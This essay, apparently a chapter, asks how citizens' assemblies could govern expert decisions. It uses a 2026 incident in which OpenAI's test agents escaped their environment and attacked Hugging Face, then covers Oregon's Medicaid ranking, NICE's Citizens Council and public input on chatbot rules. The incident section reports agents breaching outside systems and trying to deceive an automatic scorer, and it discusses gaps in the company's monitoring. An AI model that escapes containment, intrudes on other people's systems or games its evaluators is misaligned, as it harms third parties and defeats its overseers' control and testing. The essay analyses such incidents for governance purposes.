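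More recent assemblies have taken longer. In Vilnius, 39 residents met from September to December 2025 to discuss transport, according to demnext's *Notes from Vilnius’ first citizens’ assembly*. EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, reports that a 40-member Swiss assembly on AI deliberated for four days in 2025, compared with the pandemic panel's ten hours, and produced 20 proposals.

### Seven weeks in the summer of 2026

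In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The details of the training pause come from two OpenAI announcements, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

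| Date | Event or decision |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool inside OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
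| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back its largest planned run |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The company paused this training both because of the attack and because it had early evidence that a forthcoming model might be dangerously good at hacking.

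Some of these decisions had to be made before anyone could be consulted, while others took more than a month. The grouping by deadline below and the comparison with an assembly's calendar that follows are the author's own.

| Time available | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Hours | Hugging Face had to shut out the intruder and cancel stolen credentials. OpenAI had to stop running its most advanced models where they could execute code or reach the internet. |
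| Days | Hugging Face had to decide when to inform the police and the public. OpenAI had to decide when to admit responsibility and which research could safely resume. |
| Weeks | OpenAI had to decide how long to pause training, what evidence of safety to require before restarting, and how much to publish. |

No panel could have helped with the decisions that had to be made within hours. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Even the decision on when to tell the public was made within about a week.

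The decision to restart the large training run is a better candidate for a citizens' panel. It came 38 days after OpenAI's admission, and it partly concerned how much risk to accept, which is a question for citizens as well as engineers. If organisers had started on 21 July, a panel working at the pace of the pandemic project would have reported on 29 September, a month after the restart, and an ordinary jury in mid-November. A standing panel, recruited and trained beforehand, could have met for three weeks and reported on 11 August, before the restart.

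That panel would have had a poor briefing. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted on 21 July that the two companies gave materially different accounts of the attack, and that OpenAI had not disclosed what data its agents had accessed or for how long. Three days later, OpenAI still had not given a date for publishing the details (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's first statement (2026) described the agents as looking for the answers to a test, but METR and Redwood concluded in late August that the agents could already produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Members reporting on 11 August would have judged the risk of restarting without knowing this.

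### Dividing the work

The 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay on what an AI citizens' assembly should decide lists four possible tasks: stating values and acceptable risks, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing the emergency response, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. The essay argues that assemblies are well suited to the first and last tasks and badly suited to diagnosis. For the emergency response, it proposes that an assembly set limits on what officials may do in advance and leave them free to act quickly within those limits.

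It gives three reasons to keep diagnosis away from citizens: diagnosis is urgent, it requires specialist knowledge, and the information may be hazardous. The July incident supports all three. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Even then, they did not know whose agents had attacked them. OpenAI's agents had found an unknown flaw in outside software, which OpenAI did not publicly name until 28 July, after telling the supplier. Giving dozens of citizens the details before the flaw was fixed would have created a further risk.

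The organisers of the pandemic panel worked independently of the government, so they could be completely open about what they did, but they had no access to unpublished evidence. If they had worked for the government, they might have seen the trial results but could not have shown the public everything the panel had seen. An assembly on AI incidents would face the same choice between full openness and access to a company's internal records.

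### Limits for an event nobody foresees

An assembly can set a useful limit without knowing much about computer security. Take a company that must decide whether to shut down its agents when an alarm goes off. Most alarms are false, and each needless shutdown wastes time and money. Citizens could decide how many needless shutdowns they would accept to stop one real attack. If p is the chance that a given alarm is real, there will be (1 − p)/p needless shutdowns for every attack stopped. For an assembly that accepts up to 50, staff should shut the agents down whenever

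(1 − p)/p ≤ 50, so p ≥ 1/51 ≈ 2%

The assembly supplies the 50 and the engineers estimate p. After the July attack, OpenAI adopted a rule with a similar purpose. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's staff wrote the rule without an assembly, but nothing in it is too technical for citizens to debate.

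It is hard to know where such a limit will be needed. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its advanced models and on major training runs, which it considered most dangerous. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The attack came from an evaluation of how well models could hack. An assembly meeting in June would have relied on experts to identify the dangers, and it might well have set strict limits on training and public release but none on evaluations. OpenAI could then have obeyed every limit and still lost control of its agents.

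A broader rule, such as "Stop any AI system that enters somebody else's computers without permission", would have covered the case because it also applies to tests. But a company can only follow this rule once it knows about the intrusion, and OpenAI did not know until about a week after the attack peaked. A second rule would have been needed to require companies to monitor their systems well enough to notice intrusions. How much monitoring is enough is again a technical question, and the answer changes with each generation of models.

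Broad rules also leave more to interpretation. Suppose an assembly had decided that a company must pause training after a serious incident until it has shown that continuing is safe. OpenAI's two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and smaller-scale training continued while the largest run was on hold. The company and a critic could disagree about whether it had followed the rule, since the rule does not define "training" or specify who must be convinced that continuing is safe.

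The pandemic participants anticipated this problem. They wanted the app to collect only the minimum data and keep it for a limited time, perhaps 60 days, but recognised that the government might later have a good reason to keep it longer. One participant asked what process would be adequate for deciding that, and suggested an independent ethics committee. Under the Ada Lovelace Institute's own checklist, such a committee should be able to stop or change the technology, and a separate group of advisers should examine the evidence for using technology in emergencies.

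An AI company's emergency limits would need a similar board, expert enough to interpret them within hours and independent enough to rule against the company. Its members would not be a representative sample of the public, but the assembly would still have some control over them if it wrote down the reasons for each limit and a few worked examples, including hard ones. For example, the board would need to know the reason for a rule about training, such as "outsiders should not bear the risks of a company's experiments", to work out that the rule should also cover testing.

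### Judging the response afterwards

Review fits more easily into an assembly's calendar because it can wait until the facts are known. By the end of August, a panel would have had OpenAI's 37-page report and the 91-page analysis from METR and Redwood. It could have asked whether OpenAI should have noticed the attack sooner, whether Hugging Face was right to disclose it before knowing who was responsible, and whether the two days between the reports and the restart gave outsiders a fair chance to object.

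The independent analysis would have answered only some of this. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine events from 7 to 13 July, and they concentrated on what the agents did. According to Forlini, the activities leading up to the attack began in May, and OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, the day before the main attack began. A panel reviewing the company's conduct would want to know what managers knew before that decision and how they handled the weeks after 13 July. The main source for most of this is the company's own report. An assembly judging a company therefore needs the power to commission an investigation with access to records and staff.

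Limits set beforehand make the review fairer. Without them, members have to invent a standard after they know how badly things went, when almost any missed signal looks obvious. The review can also fix gaps in the limits: if the rules agreed in June didn't cover tests, the panel that meets in September can add them. This is too late for the people harmed in July. The next unprecedented event may also fall outside the new rules, so the arrangement is most useful for emergencies that resemble an earlier one.

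### Asking a model what citizens would have wanted

A predicted verdict is fast enough for decisions due within hours. A model could estimate in minutes how a panel would vote on whether to keep a set of AI agents running while engineers investigate an alarm. People may be tempted to use such estimates to fill gaps in limits written beforehand.

But past verdicts help a model least when an event is unprecedented. Earlier panels on AI considered different questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, for example, describes an October 2025 deliberative poll in which 202 people across the United States discussed a Colorado law on decision-making algorithms. Nobody asked them how long a company should pause its research after its agents attack another company. A model might reasonably infer from earlier panels that citizens would want openness and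 independent oversight, but it would have much less basis for predicting whether they would prefer a pause of two weeks or six months.

Some emergency decisions don't require a prediction. Almost everyone would have wanted the agents out of Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI didn't need a simulated panel to know that. Predictions would be more valuable where people disagree, as they might about the length of the pause, but the model is also more likely to be wrong about how their views split when the question is new.

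No validation panel could report in time to catch the mistake. Food dispatchers can look again when the models' votes are close, but in an emergency only the staff on duty are available to handle a doubtful case. A panel convened later can check the prediction only imperfectly, because the question on 13 July was what citizens would have decided when nobody knew who the attacker was, and members meeting in September would know that it was OpenAI's own agents. Organisers could limit the briefing to the facts available on 13 July, but members would still remember the news. As the Cummings affair showed, news can also change how much people trust the institution asking for their confidence, so a forecast that was right in the first week of a crisis may be wrong by the third.

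Testing before an emergency is more promising. Organisers could invent a range of incidents, put some of them to real panels and compare the verdicts with the model's sealed predictions. To imitate surprise, the developer could keep one type of incident, such as those that begin during a test, out of the training data and measure how much accuracy falls on it. A large fall would be a warning against relying on the model when something new happens. A small one would be encouraging, though the test would still cover only incidents that somebody had imagined.

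The model needs a briefing on the incident, but a commercial model's safety filters may block it. This happened when Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, so its staff used an openly available model on their own machines. If a company in OpenAI's position ran its predictor on the same research computers as the agents, it would have to shut down the predictor along with everything else. The company would also be consulting its own model about its own conduct when it had an interest in the answer.

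To limit the damage from wrong predictions, a company could treat a predicted vote to stop as a reason to pause, but never treat a predicted vote to continue as permission to exceed the limits a real assembly had set. This suits a training run, which OpenAI could restart later, although the company says its new safeguards caused great cost and delay. It suits a pandemic less well, because neither releasing a contact tracing app nor holding it back is plainly the cautious choice. If the app works, another month's delay also puts lives at risk.

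## Health care rationing: citizens set values and experts rule on treatments

An assembly that writes limits for officials to apply in an emergency relies on an older division of labour. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argued in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) that citizens in a democracy should choose the aims of policy and leave the means to people trained to find them. Citizens need to know what they want from a health service, which they can do without knowing how a kidney drug works. In his view, they remain in charge as long as everyone else sincerely pursues the aims they chose.

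If this approach works, a few public judgements can govern thousands of technical decisions. Two health systems have tried it. In Oregon, a commission used the public's values to rank 709 treatments. In England, a standing panel of citizens advised the body that decides which drugs the health service should pay for.

### Collecting values in Oregon

In 1989, Medicaid, the American programme that funds health care for people on low incomes, covered only some Oregonians below the federal poverty line. The state legislature decided to cover them all and pay for it by covering fewer treatments. It created a commission of five physicians, a public health nurse, a social worker and four health care consumers to rank treatments by importance. Legislators would fund the list from the top until the money ran out, but could not change the order.

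The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) reports that more than 1,500 people attended the commission's 12 public hearings. A civic group called Oregon Health Decisions also ran 47 community meetings. The commission had hoped to survey people's preferences at these meetings, but each lasted only two hours, so the organisers settled for finding values that the participants shared. They identified 13, including prevention, equity, quality of life, cost-effectiveness and community compassion. Nobody ranked the values or established how much of one people would give up for another.

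The commission got its numbers from a telephone survey. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992), interviewers made about 4,500 calls to complete 1,001 interviews of 30 to 40 minutes each. People rated 23 symptoms and six limits on everyday activity from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). They had to imagine that each problem was permanent and was their only one. The survey measured how bad people thought it would be to live with problems such as burns or depression, but not which patients they thought the state should treat first.

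### From ratings to a ranking

The commission ranked condition-treatment pairs, such as appendicitis and removal of the appendix. Most pairs had little published research on results, so doctors estimated how likely each outcome was five years later, with and without treatment. The commission then gave each outcome a quality score based on the survey.

The scoring method came from a scale that the psychologist Robert Kaplan had developed in California. It starts at 1 for good health and subtracts something for each problem. On Kaplan's original weights, a missing or paralysed limb takes off 0.333 and using a wheelchair without help takes off 0.060, so someone with both problems scores

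1 − 0.333 − 0.060 = 0.607

The benefit of a treatment is the difference it makes to the average score:

net benefit = Σ (chance × score, with treatment) − Σ (chance × score, without treatment)

The first ranking also took account of cost and of how long the benefit lasted:

cost per unit of benefit = cost / (net benefit × years it lasts)

The treatment with the lowest cost per unit came first. David Hadorn, a physician who advised the commission, published some of the figures in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991). A splint for a painful jaw joint ranked next to surgery for appendicitis, which can be fatal.

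| | Cost | Net benefit | Years it lasts | Cost per unit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Splint for jaw pain | $98.51 | 0.16 | 5 | about $123 |
| Surgery for appendicitis | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | about $123 |

The splint ranked one place higher than the appendix operation. Their scores were almost equal because one appendix operation costs as much as 58 splints, and 58 people with less jaw pain for five years gain about as many units as one person who lives another 48 years (58 × 0.16 × 5 ≈ 46, and 0.97 × 48 ≈ 47).

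William Gregory, the accountant who chaired the commission, called the first list of 1990 "disastrous", and CancerNetwork's *Oregon Implements Plan Using Prioritized List Medical Services* quotes his complaint that the computer made diaper rash a top concern. DiPrete and Coffman write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions.

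### Bad data or missing values?

DiPrete and Coffman, who worked on the Oregon plan, conclude that this kind of formula can measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it. Hadorn's explanation was that the formula left out the special duty people feel to rescue someone whose life is in danger.

The physician David Eddy partly blamed the data. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter to a medical journal, summarises his view that the costs contained errors and the descriptions of health states were imprecise. He also thought the commission had left out important values, including the duty to rescue, and had misapplied the method.

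Better data would have changed the rank of many treatments. If the splint had cost 200 dollars, it would have scored 250 dollars per unit and ranked well below the appendix operation. But under this formula any treatment that is cheap enough can still rank above a life-saving one, so correcting the costs would only have changed which minor treatments ranked too high. The survey could not have revealed the problem, because each person rated symptoms one at a time and never had to compare 58 sore jaws with one death.

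The evidence that the public rejected the results of its own values is weaker than common accounts of the episode suggest. *Priority setting in health care*, a comparison of eight countries, attributes the end of the first method to public outcry, but DiPrete and Coffman say that the list conflicted with the judgement of all the commissioners, both physicians and laypeople. Nobody asked the 1,001 people in the survey to review the list. Many of them would probably have objected to the ranking of appendicitis, but they might have disagreed with the commissioners about less obvious cases.

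### Reordering the list by hand

The commission next sorted the treatments into 17 categories and ranked those first. Each commissioner scored every category from 1 to 10 on its value to society, its value to someone who might need it, and whether it was essential to basic care. They also gave each of these three tests a weight of up to 100. In the commission's own example, infertility services might score 2, 10 and 1. With weights of, say, 80, 40 and 100, the category would get

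80 × 2 + 40 × 10 + 100 × 1 = 660

out of a possible 2,200. The commissioners compared scores, argued over large differences and could revise them before the staff took the average. Infertility services came fifteenth. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery, such as appendix surgery, came first, and diaper rash was now in the fourteenth category.

Within most categories, net benefit determined the initial order, and cost was not considered. The commissioners then moved individual pairs that seemed out of place, based on factors such as public health, the number of people affected and the cost of leaving a condition untreated. The legislature was to fund 587 of the 709 pairs. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992) found that the list was neither irrational nor discriminatory and appeared acceptable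 to Oregonians, but concluded that the ranking ultimately depended on the commissioners' judgement.

The public's values therefore shaped the final list mostly through the eleven commissioners' interpretation of them. The word "equity", for instance, came from the community meetings, but the commissioners decided how much it should count. This is a reasonable way to make policy, but it doesn't fully separate citizens' choice of aims from experts' choice of means.

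Later figures suggest that a formula can need less correction. In its *Prioritization Methodology* (2013), the Oregon Health Authority reports that commissioners adjusted more than 70 per cent of items by hand under the earlier method, but fewer than 5 per cent under one introduced in 2008. The newer method has nine weighted categories and scores each treatment on factors such as suffering, effects on other people and effectiveness, using cost only to break ties. The commissioners still used a good deal of judgement in choosing the weights and scores, but most of it now went into the formula, where other people could inspect it.

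### The federal objection

Oregon needed federal permission to change its Medicaid programme. The federal health department refused in a letter of 3 August 1992, saying the ranking could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. DiPrete and Coffman explain that the department's lawyers thought the public's answers might have brought prejudice against disabled people into the ranking.

The arithmetic explains their worry. On Kaplan's weights, a treatment that saves someone who will then use a wheelchair because of a paralysed limb scores 0.607 units a year, while one that saves someone and returns them to perfect health scores 1. If the two cost the same, the second ranks higher, although both save a life. By 1991 net benefit mattered much less to the order, but the new categories made a similar distinction. Life-saving treatments that led to full recovery came first, and those that didn't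 came third, behind maternity care.

The commissioners did not think their method was biased, but they removed the survey data to get the plan approved. They also had to drop most other measures of how well patients do after treatment, so they relied even more on their own judgement. The federal government approved the plan in March 1993, and Oregon began using the list in February 1994, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*. An advocate's later testimony to the state legislature, *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, cited the 1992 letter in support of a ban on a closely related measure.

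The federal objection raises a different problem from the appendicitis ranking. It would have applied even if most Oregonians had approved of every line on the list, because the law protects a minority from some of the majority's values. A panel that hears from people who use wheelchairs may also rate their lives quite differently than someone answering a telephone survey would.

The list had less effect in practice than its supporters or critics expected. The Incidental Economist's *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb* cites research by Oberlander and colleagues finding that Oregon excluded very few services and saved only about 2 per cent.

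### England's Citizens Council

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost. Its expert committees measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or two years in a state rated half as good. For most of the period described here, a treatment that cost more than £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra QALY needed special justification.

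In 2002, NICE set up a Citizens Council of about 30 people to advise on the values behind such decisions. It chose volunteers who were broadly representative of the adult population. By 2016 they met once a year for two days, heard experts with different views and worked through exercises, according to iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of* (2016). They did not comment on particular drugs. Their conclusions went into *Social value judgements*, a document that guided NICE's committees, and some also went into NICE's methods.

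An early question for the NICE Citizens Council was whether a patient's age should matter. Members' answers depended on the reason for considering age, which a single yes-or-no vote would not have shown. Twenty-five members thought NICE could be more generous to an age group that was more likely to benefit from a treatment. But 22 opposed favouring people because of the social roles they have at a certain age, such as raising children, and 21 opposed favouring the young because they had had less chance to experience life. An appraisal committee can apply these distinctions to a drug that did not exist when the Council met.

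In 2006, the Council considered whether NICE should exceed its usual limits to save an identifiable person in immediate danger. Most members thought it should in exceptional cases. NICE decided that its existing principles were enough and declined to adopt such a rule in the 2008 edition of *Social value judgements*, because the money would come from other, unidentified patients. Hadorn had found the same duty to rescue missing from Oregon's first list, and Oregon's commissioners changed their ranking to account for it.

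NICE was free to do so because the Council only gave advice. *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health* explains that NICE's decisions ultimately reflect the values its Board endorses, and that the Council was one of several influences, along with government policy, research and public consultation. Citizens therefore did not have the final word on aims. There is a good argument for this, since 30 people meeting for two days may overlook those who would lose out.

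### A few questions for many appraisals

*Health Innovation and Value* (2009) was the twelfth report of the NICE Citizens Council. By then, NICE's sequentially numbered appraisals of drugs and other technologies had reached about 170, or about 14 for every Council report. The Council produced around 18 reports in all, and the number of appraisals passed 1,000 in 2024.

Citizens can therefore guide many more decisions than they could make themselves. But a committee of experts still usually spent months on each appraisal, and NICE completed only about 40 a year on average. An AI company with millions of decisions would need experts to write rules that a machine can apply, and Oregon's first list shows why someone should check the results of such rules before using them.

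NICE no longer has a standing council. Its current programme, NICE Listens, recruits a new group for each topic. In 2021, for example, NICE had a research agency run workshops on health inequalities with 28 members of the public. New recruits bring fresh views but lack the experience that Council members gained over successive meetings. That experience could make members more critical. Before a meeting on severe illness in January 2008, several members had expressed doubts about the QALY, and the Council had suggested discussing it formally.

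### How much evidence is enough?

The division between aims and means assumes that experts can do their part without making their own value judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner denied this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never fully proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we would want to be much more certain that a drug has no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk.

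Suppose a committee believes that a new cancer drug works with probability p. Let a be the harm of paying for it if it doesn't work, since the money could have treated others, and b the harm of refusing it if it does. Paying for it causes less expected harm when

(1 − p) × a < p × b, so p > a / (a + b)

The committee should pay for the drug once p exceeds 20 per cent if a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a wrong approval, but only once p exceeds 80 per cent if a wrong approval is four times as bad as a wrong refusal. Two committees with the same evidence could therefore reach opposite decisions, and they can't work out from medical training which ratio is right.

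The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability that a hypothesis is true and let somebody else decide. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because scientists make similar decisions in arriving at that probability. Heather Douglas's *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) traces these decisions through the research process, including how scientists interpret ambiguous data. A pathologist, for example, has to decide whether an unclear tissue sample shows a tumour, and a mistake could mean a false alarm or a missed tumour. Douglas thinks values may properly influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but must never replace evidence.

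For Oregon's list, the commission counted a condition as fatal if at least 1 per cent of untreated patients would die, and counted a treatment as preventing death only if it reduced deaths by at least a quarter over five years. A disease that would kill 0.9 per cent of untreated patients was therefore classed as nonfatal, and its treatment would normally belong in a lower category. The commission needed some threshold, but the 13 community values don't indicate where to set it.

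England's rules on severe illness show how a technical definition can reopen a question that citizens have already considered. In 2008, a member of the NICE Citizens Council asked NICE's clinical director what "severity" meant. He replied that NICE had no agreed definition and that the members would have to discuss it, the Council recorded. The members wanted to keep the QALY but asked for a thorough review of it, and suggested adding something about severity to *Social value judgements*. NICE instead introduced a more generous rule in 2009 for drugs that extend life for patients near death, then replaced it with severity weights in January 2022, according to Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*.

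Under these weights, NICE multiplies a treatment's QALYs by 1.2 if patients with the disease lose at least 12 QALYs compared with healthy people of the same age, or at least 85 per cent of the QALYs they would otherwise have had. It multiplies them by 1.7 if patients lose at least 18 QALYs, or at least 95 per cent. With the 1.7 weight, a treatment that costs £40,000 per QALY is treated as costing about £23,500 (40,000 / 1.7), so the choice of weight can determine whether patients get it.

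Treatment qualifies for the 1.2 weight if a disease deprives a 40-year-old of 13 of the 33 QALYs they could otherwise expect, but not if it deprives an 80-year-old of the same proportion, about 2.4 of six. Although older patients can still qualify through the percentage test, the rule gives younger patients extra weight for having more years to lose, which is close to a reason that 21 members of the Council had rejected.

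### Putting the thresholds to citizens

When an expert finding depends on a value judgement, experts can ask the public to make that judgement. Citizens could say how much worse it is to refuse a useful drug than to pay for a useless one. Similarly, they could set a limit on needless shutdowns of AI agents.

NICE has tried this with some fairly technical choices. In 2011 it asked the Council how to value future costs and benefits. At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year, a healthy year gained in 20 years' time counts for about half as much as one gained today (1 / 1.035²⁰ ≈ 0.50), so the choice of rate can decide whether a vaccine is worth buying. Members worried that this undervalued public health measures. The Council's *How should NICE assess future costs and health benefits?* records that they then heard that the effect seldom matters in practice, because most such measures are so cheap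 or effective. They had little means of checking this.

In May 2025, NICE commissioned The Social Agency to hold a public dialogue on severity in four workshops. The organisers acknowledged that the main challenge was making an extremely complex subject accessible to people without training in health economics. NICE's recommendations afterwards included exploring whether the severity weights should take account of age, burdens on families and carers, and pressure on the health service. Citizens can evidently contribute to such questions, but it took four workshops to discuss one part of a formula.

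An appraisal involves too many such choices to put them all to a panel. Experts can narrow them down by testing which ones affect what gets funded. Oregon's staff could have rerun the list with the threshold for a fatal disease at 0.5 and 2 per cent instead of 1. If almost no treatments had crossed the funding line, they could have kept their own figure. If a treatment for a common disease had gained or lost funding, a panel should have considered the threshold. Experts can test only the choices they recognise as choices, so somebody from outside the field should look for others. In some assemblies, experts work beside the members throughout, which gives citizens more opportunities to ask questions.

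Citizens should also see some of the rulings before anyone adopts them. If Oregon had shown a panel 60 randomly chosen pairs of adjacent treatments from the 1990 list and asked whether each pair was in an acceptable order, the members would have had a fair chance of seeing a pair like the splint and the appendix operation. Their objections would have been more informative than the commissioners' manual corrections, because they would have shown which value the formula had left out and whether the public shared the commissioners' view of it. A developer who trains a model on citizens' general principles can run the same check on the model's individual decisions.

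## Rules for chatbots: the public sets aims and experts write the rules

Oregon's commissioners could read all 709 lines of their ranking and move a treatment that looked out of place. Nobody can read every reply a chatbot gives, so bad results are harder to notice and the rules behind them matter more. AI companies have begun asking the public about those rules.

### A constitution from 1,127 suggestions

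In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco research group, asked Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot and trained a model on the result. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe recruiting 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography, and screening out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI.

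Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. The researchers supplied 21 starting examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

During moderation, the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, leaving 275 statements. They considered "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. Many AI agents can now send email, so the same suggestion would raise a policy question.

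To choose among the rest, the researchers divided participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and multiplied the groups' rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The final list contains the highest-scoring statements, up to a total of 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at about 0.72. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports scores 0.74 and qualifies. Suppose instead that group A makes up 70 per cent of participants and group B the rest, and that 95 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B support a statement. Almost 85 per cent of all participants agree with it, but it is excluded because it scores only 0.57.

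The process requires much more than a majority to adopt a principle, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it a kind of majority rule. A dissenting group can block a principle, but however strongly a minority feels, it can't get one adopted unless the other group also wants it.

Three researchers then merged similar statements by hand, so that an idea suggested by several people would not count several times. They also reworded the statements as instructions for comparing replies. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

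Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, including accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well in mathematics and language, but the public's showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, and Anthropic's declined to answer.

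On questions from opinion surveys, however, the public's model was slightly less representative of Americans of every political leaning. The researchers think this is because it declined to give political opinions more often. People may want a chatbot to keep quiet about matters they have firm views on, so a model can follow the public's wishes without matching the public's opinions. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, so all these comparisons are indirect evidence.

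### Why the votes are not an assembly's verdict

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a policy memo, describes the process as deliberative. Participants read other people's suggestions, but they heard no expert witnesses and had no discussion with one another. They voted on one statement at a time, and each cast fewer than 40 votes on average.

Participants also never had to choose between principles. Under the public's constitution, answers should be clear and concise, and they should also reflect all sides of a question. A short reply about abortion can't fully do both. An assembly would have had to argue about which matters more, but Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left such trade-offs to the model. They write that choosing between conflicting principles will need much more human input.

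### Separating wishes from predictions

Like the Korean vote on nuclear power, a vote on a chatbot's rules reflects both people's values and their beliefs about what would happen. Suppose two people vote on whether a chatbot should immediately give a suicidal user the number of a crisis line. Both want the user to survive. One votes yes because they expect the number to raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The other votes no because they expect the user to feel dismissed and stop talking, which would lower the chance by 5 points. They disagree about psychology, but their votes look like a disagreement about values.

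Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, call this problem normative-empirical conflation. They model a person's approval of a reply as a sum over objectives:

approval = Σ (how much the person wants the objective × how much they expect the reply to change its chance)

In their method, the public endorses objectives, experts write rules that they expect to achieve those objectives, and a language model scores replies against the rules. Oregon and NICE tried the same division between aims and means in health care.

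They tested it on three kinds of mental health message: requests for information or messages about problems too mild to diagnose, non-urgent requests for help, and high-risk messages, in which someone may be in imminent danger or can barely function.

The process of setting objectives began with an online dialogue among about 300 Americans on Remesh, a platform run by the company where Konya works. Participants learned about the subject, considered their own experiences and difficult trade-offs, and then proposed good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. They produced more than 1,000 statements. About ten people voted on each, and a model predicted how the others would have voted.

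The researchers then scored each statement by its support in the segment of participants, such as an age group or political party, that liked it least. GPT-4 turned the high-scoring statements into draft objectives, and seven mental health experts edited them. In a second dialogue, about 300 people voted on the edited versions, which was a useful safeguard because the predicted votes and the editing could both have distorted what the first group wanted. The researchers kept objectives with more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in every segment.

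Between 96 and 98 per cent of voters supported each final set, and support was at least 92 per cent even in the least favourable segment. The participants were unusually keen on AI, with 29 per cent more excited than concerned about it, compared with 10 per cent in a national survey. Hispanic Americans were underrepresented, making up 6 per cent of participants but 19 per cent of the population. Since support was high in every segment, these imbalances probably matter less for the final vote than for which objectives people proposed.

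An earlier project by some of the same researchers had won 76 per cent support for a policy on how chatbots should discuss mental health. Konya and colleagues suspect that support rose because people no longer had to agree about what a policy would achieve. Support may also have risen because the objectives are harder to oppose, since few people would vote against "The user avoids impulsive actions". The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the public did not vote on the experts' rules.

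**From objectives to rules.** Seven mental health experts helped to write and refine between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of message, starting from a mixture of their own suggestions and GPT-4's. Several experts then judged whether each rule would help, hurt or not affect each objective. If five out of seven think a rule would help and one thinks it would hurt, its alignment with that objective is

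5/7 − 1/7 ≈ 0.57

A rule's weight is its average alignment with all the objectives for that kind of message. The weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, with an average of 0.35. A low weight is hard to interpret because different expert opinions can produce the same number. A rule gets 0.33 if every expert thinks it would help six of 18 objectives without affecting the others, but also if a third of the experts think it would help all 18 and the rest think it would do nothing.

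**From rules to replies.** GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judged on a five-point scale how well a reply followed each rule, from −1 for breaking it to 1 for following it. The final score is a weighted average:

score = Σ (how well the reply follows the rule × the rule's weight) / Σ weights

To test the scores, mental health experts rated 65 replies directly against the objectives. The correlation between scores and ratings was 0.841, where 1 is a perfect match, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.75 to 0.90. A randomly chosen reply that the experts considered aligned scored higher than a randomly chosen one they considered misaligned about 96 per cent of the time.

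### One reply, scored

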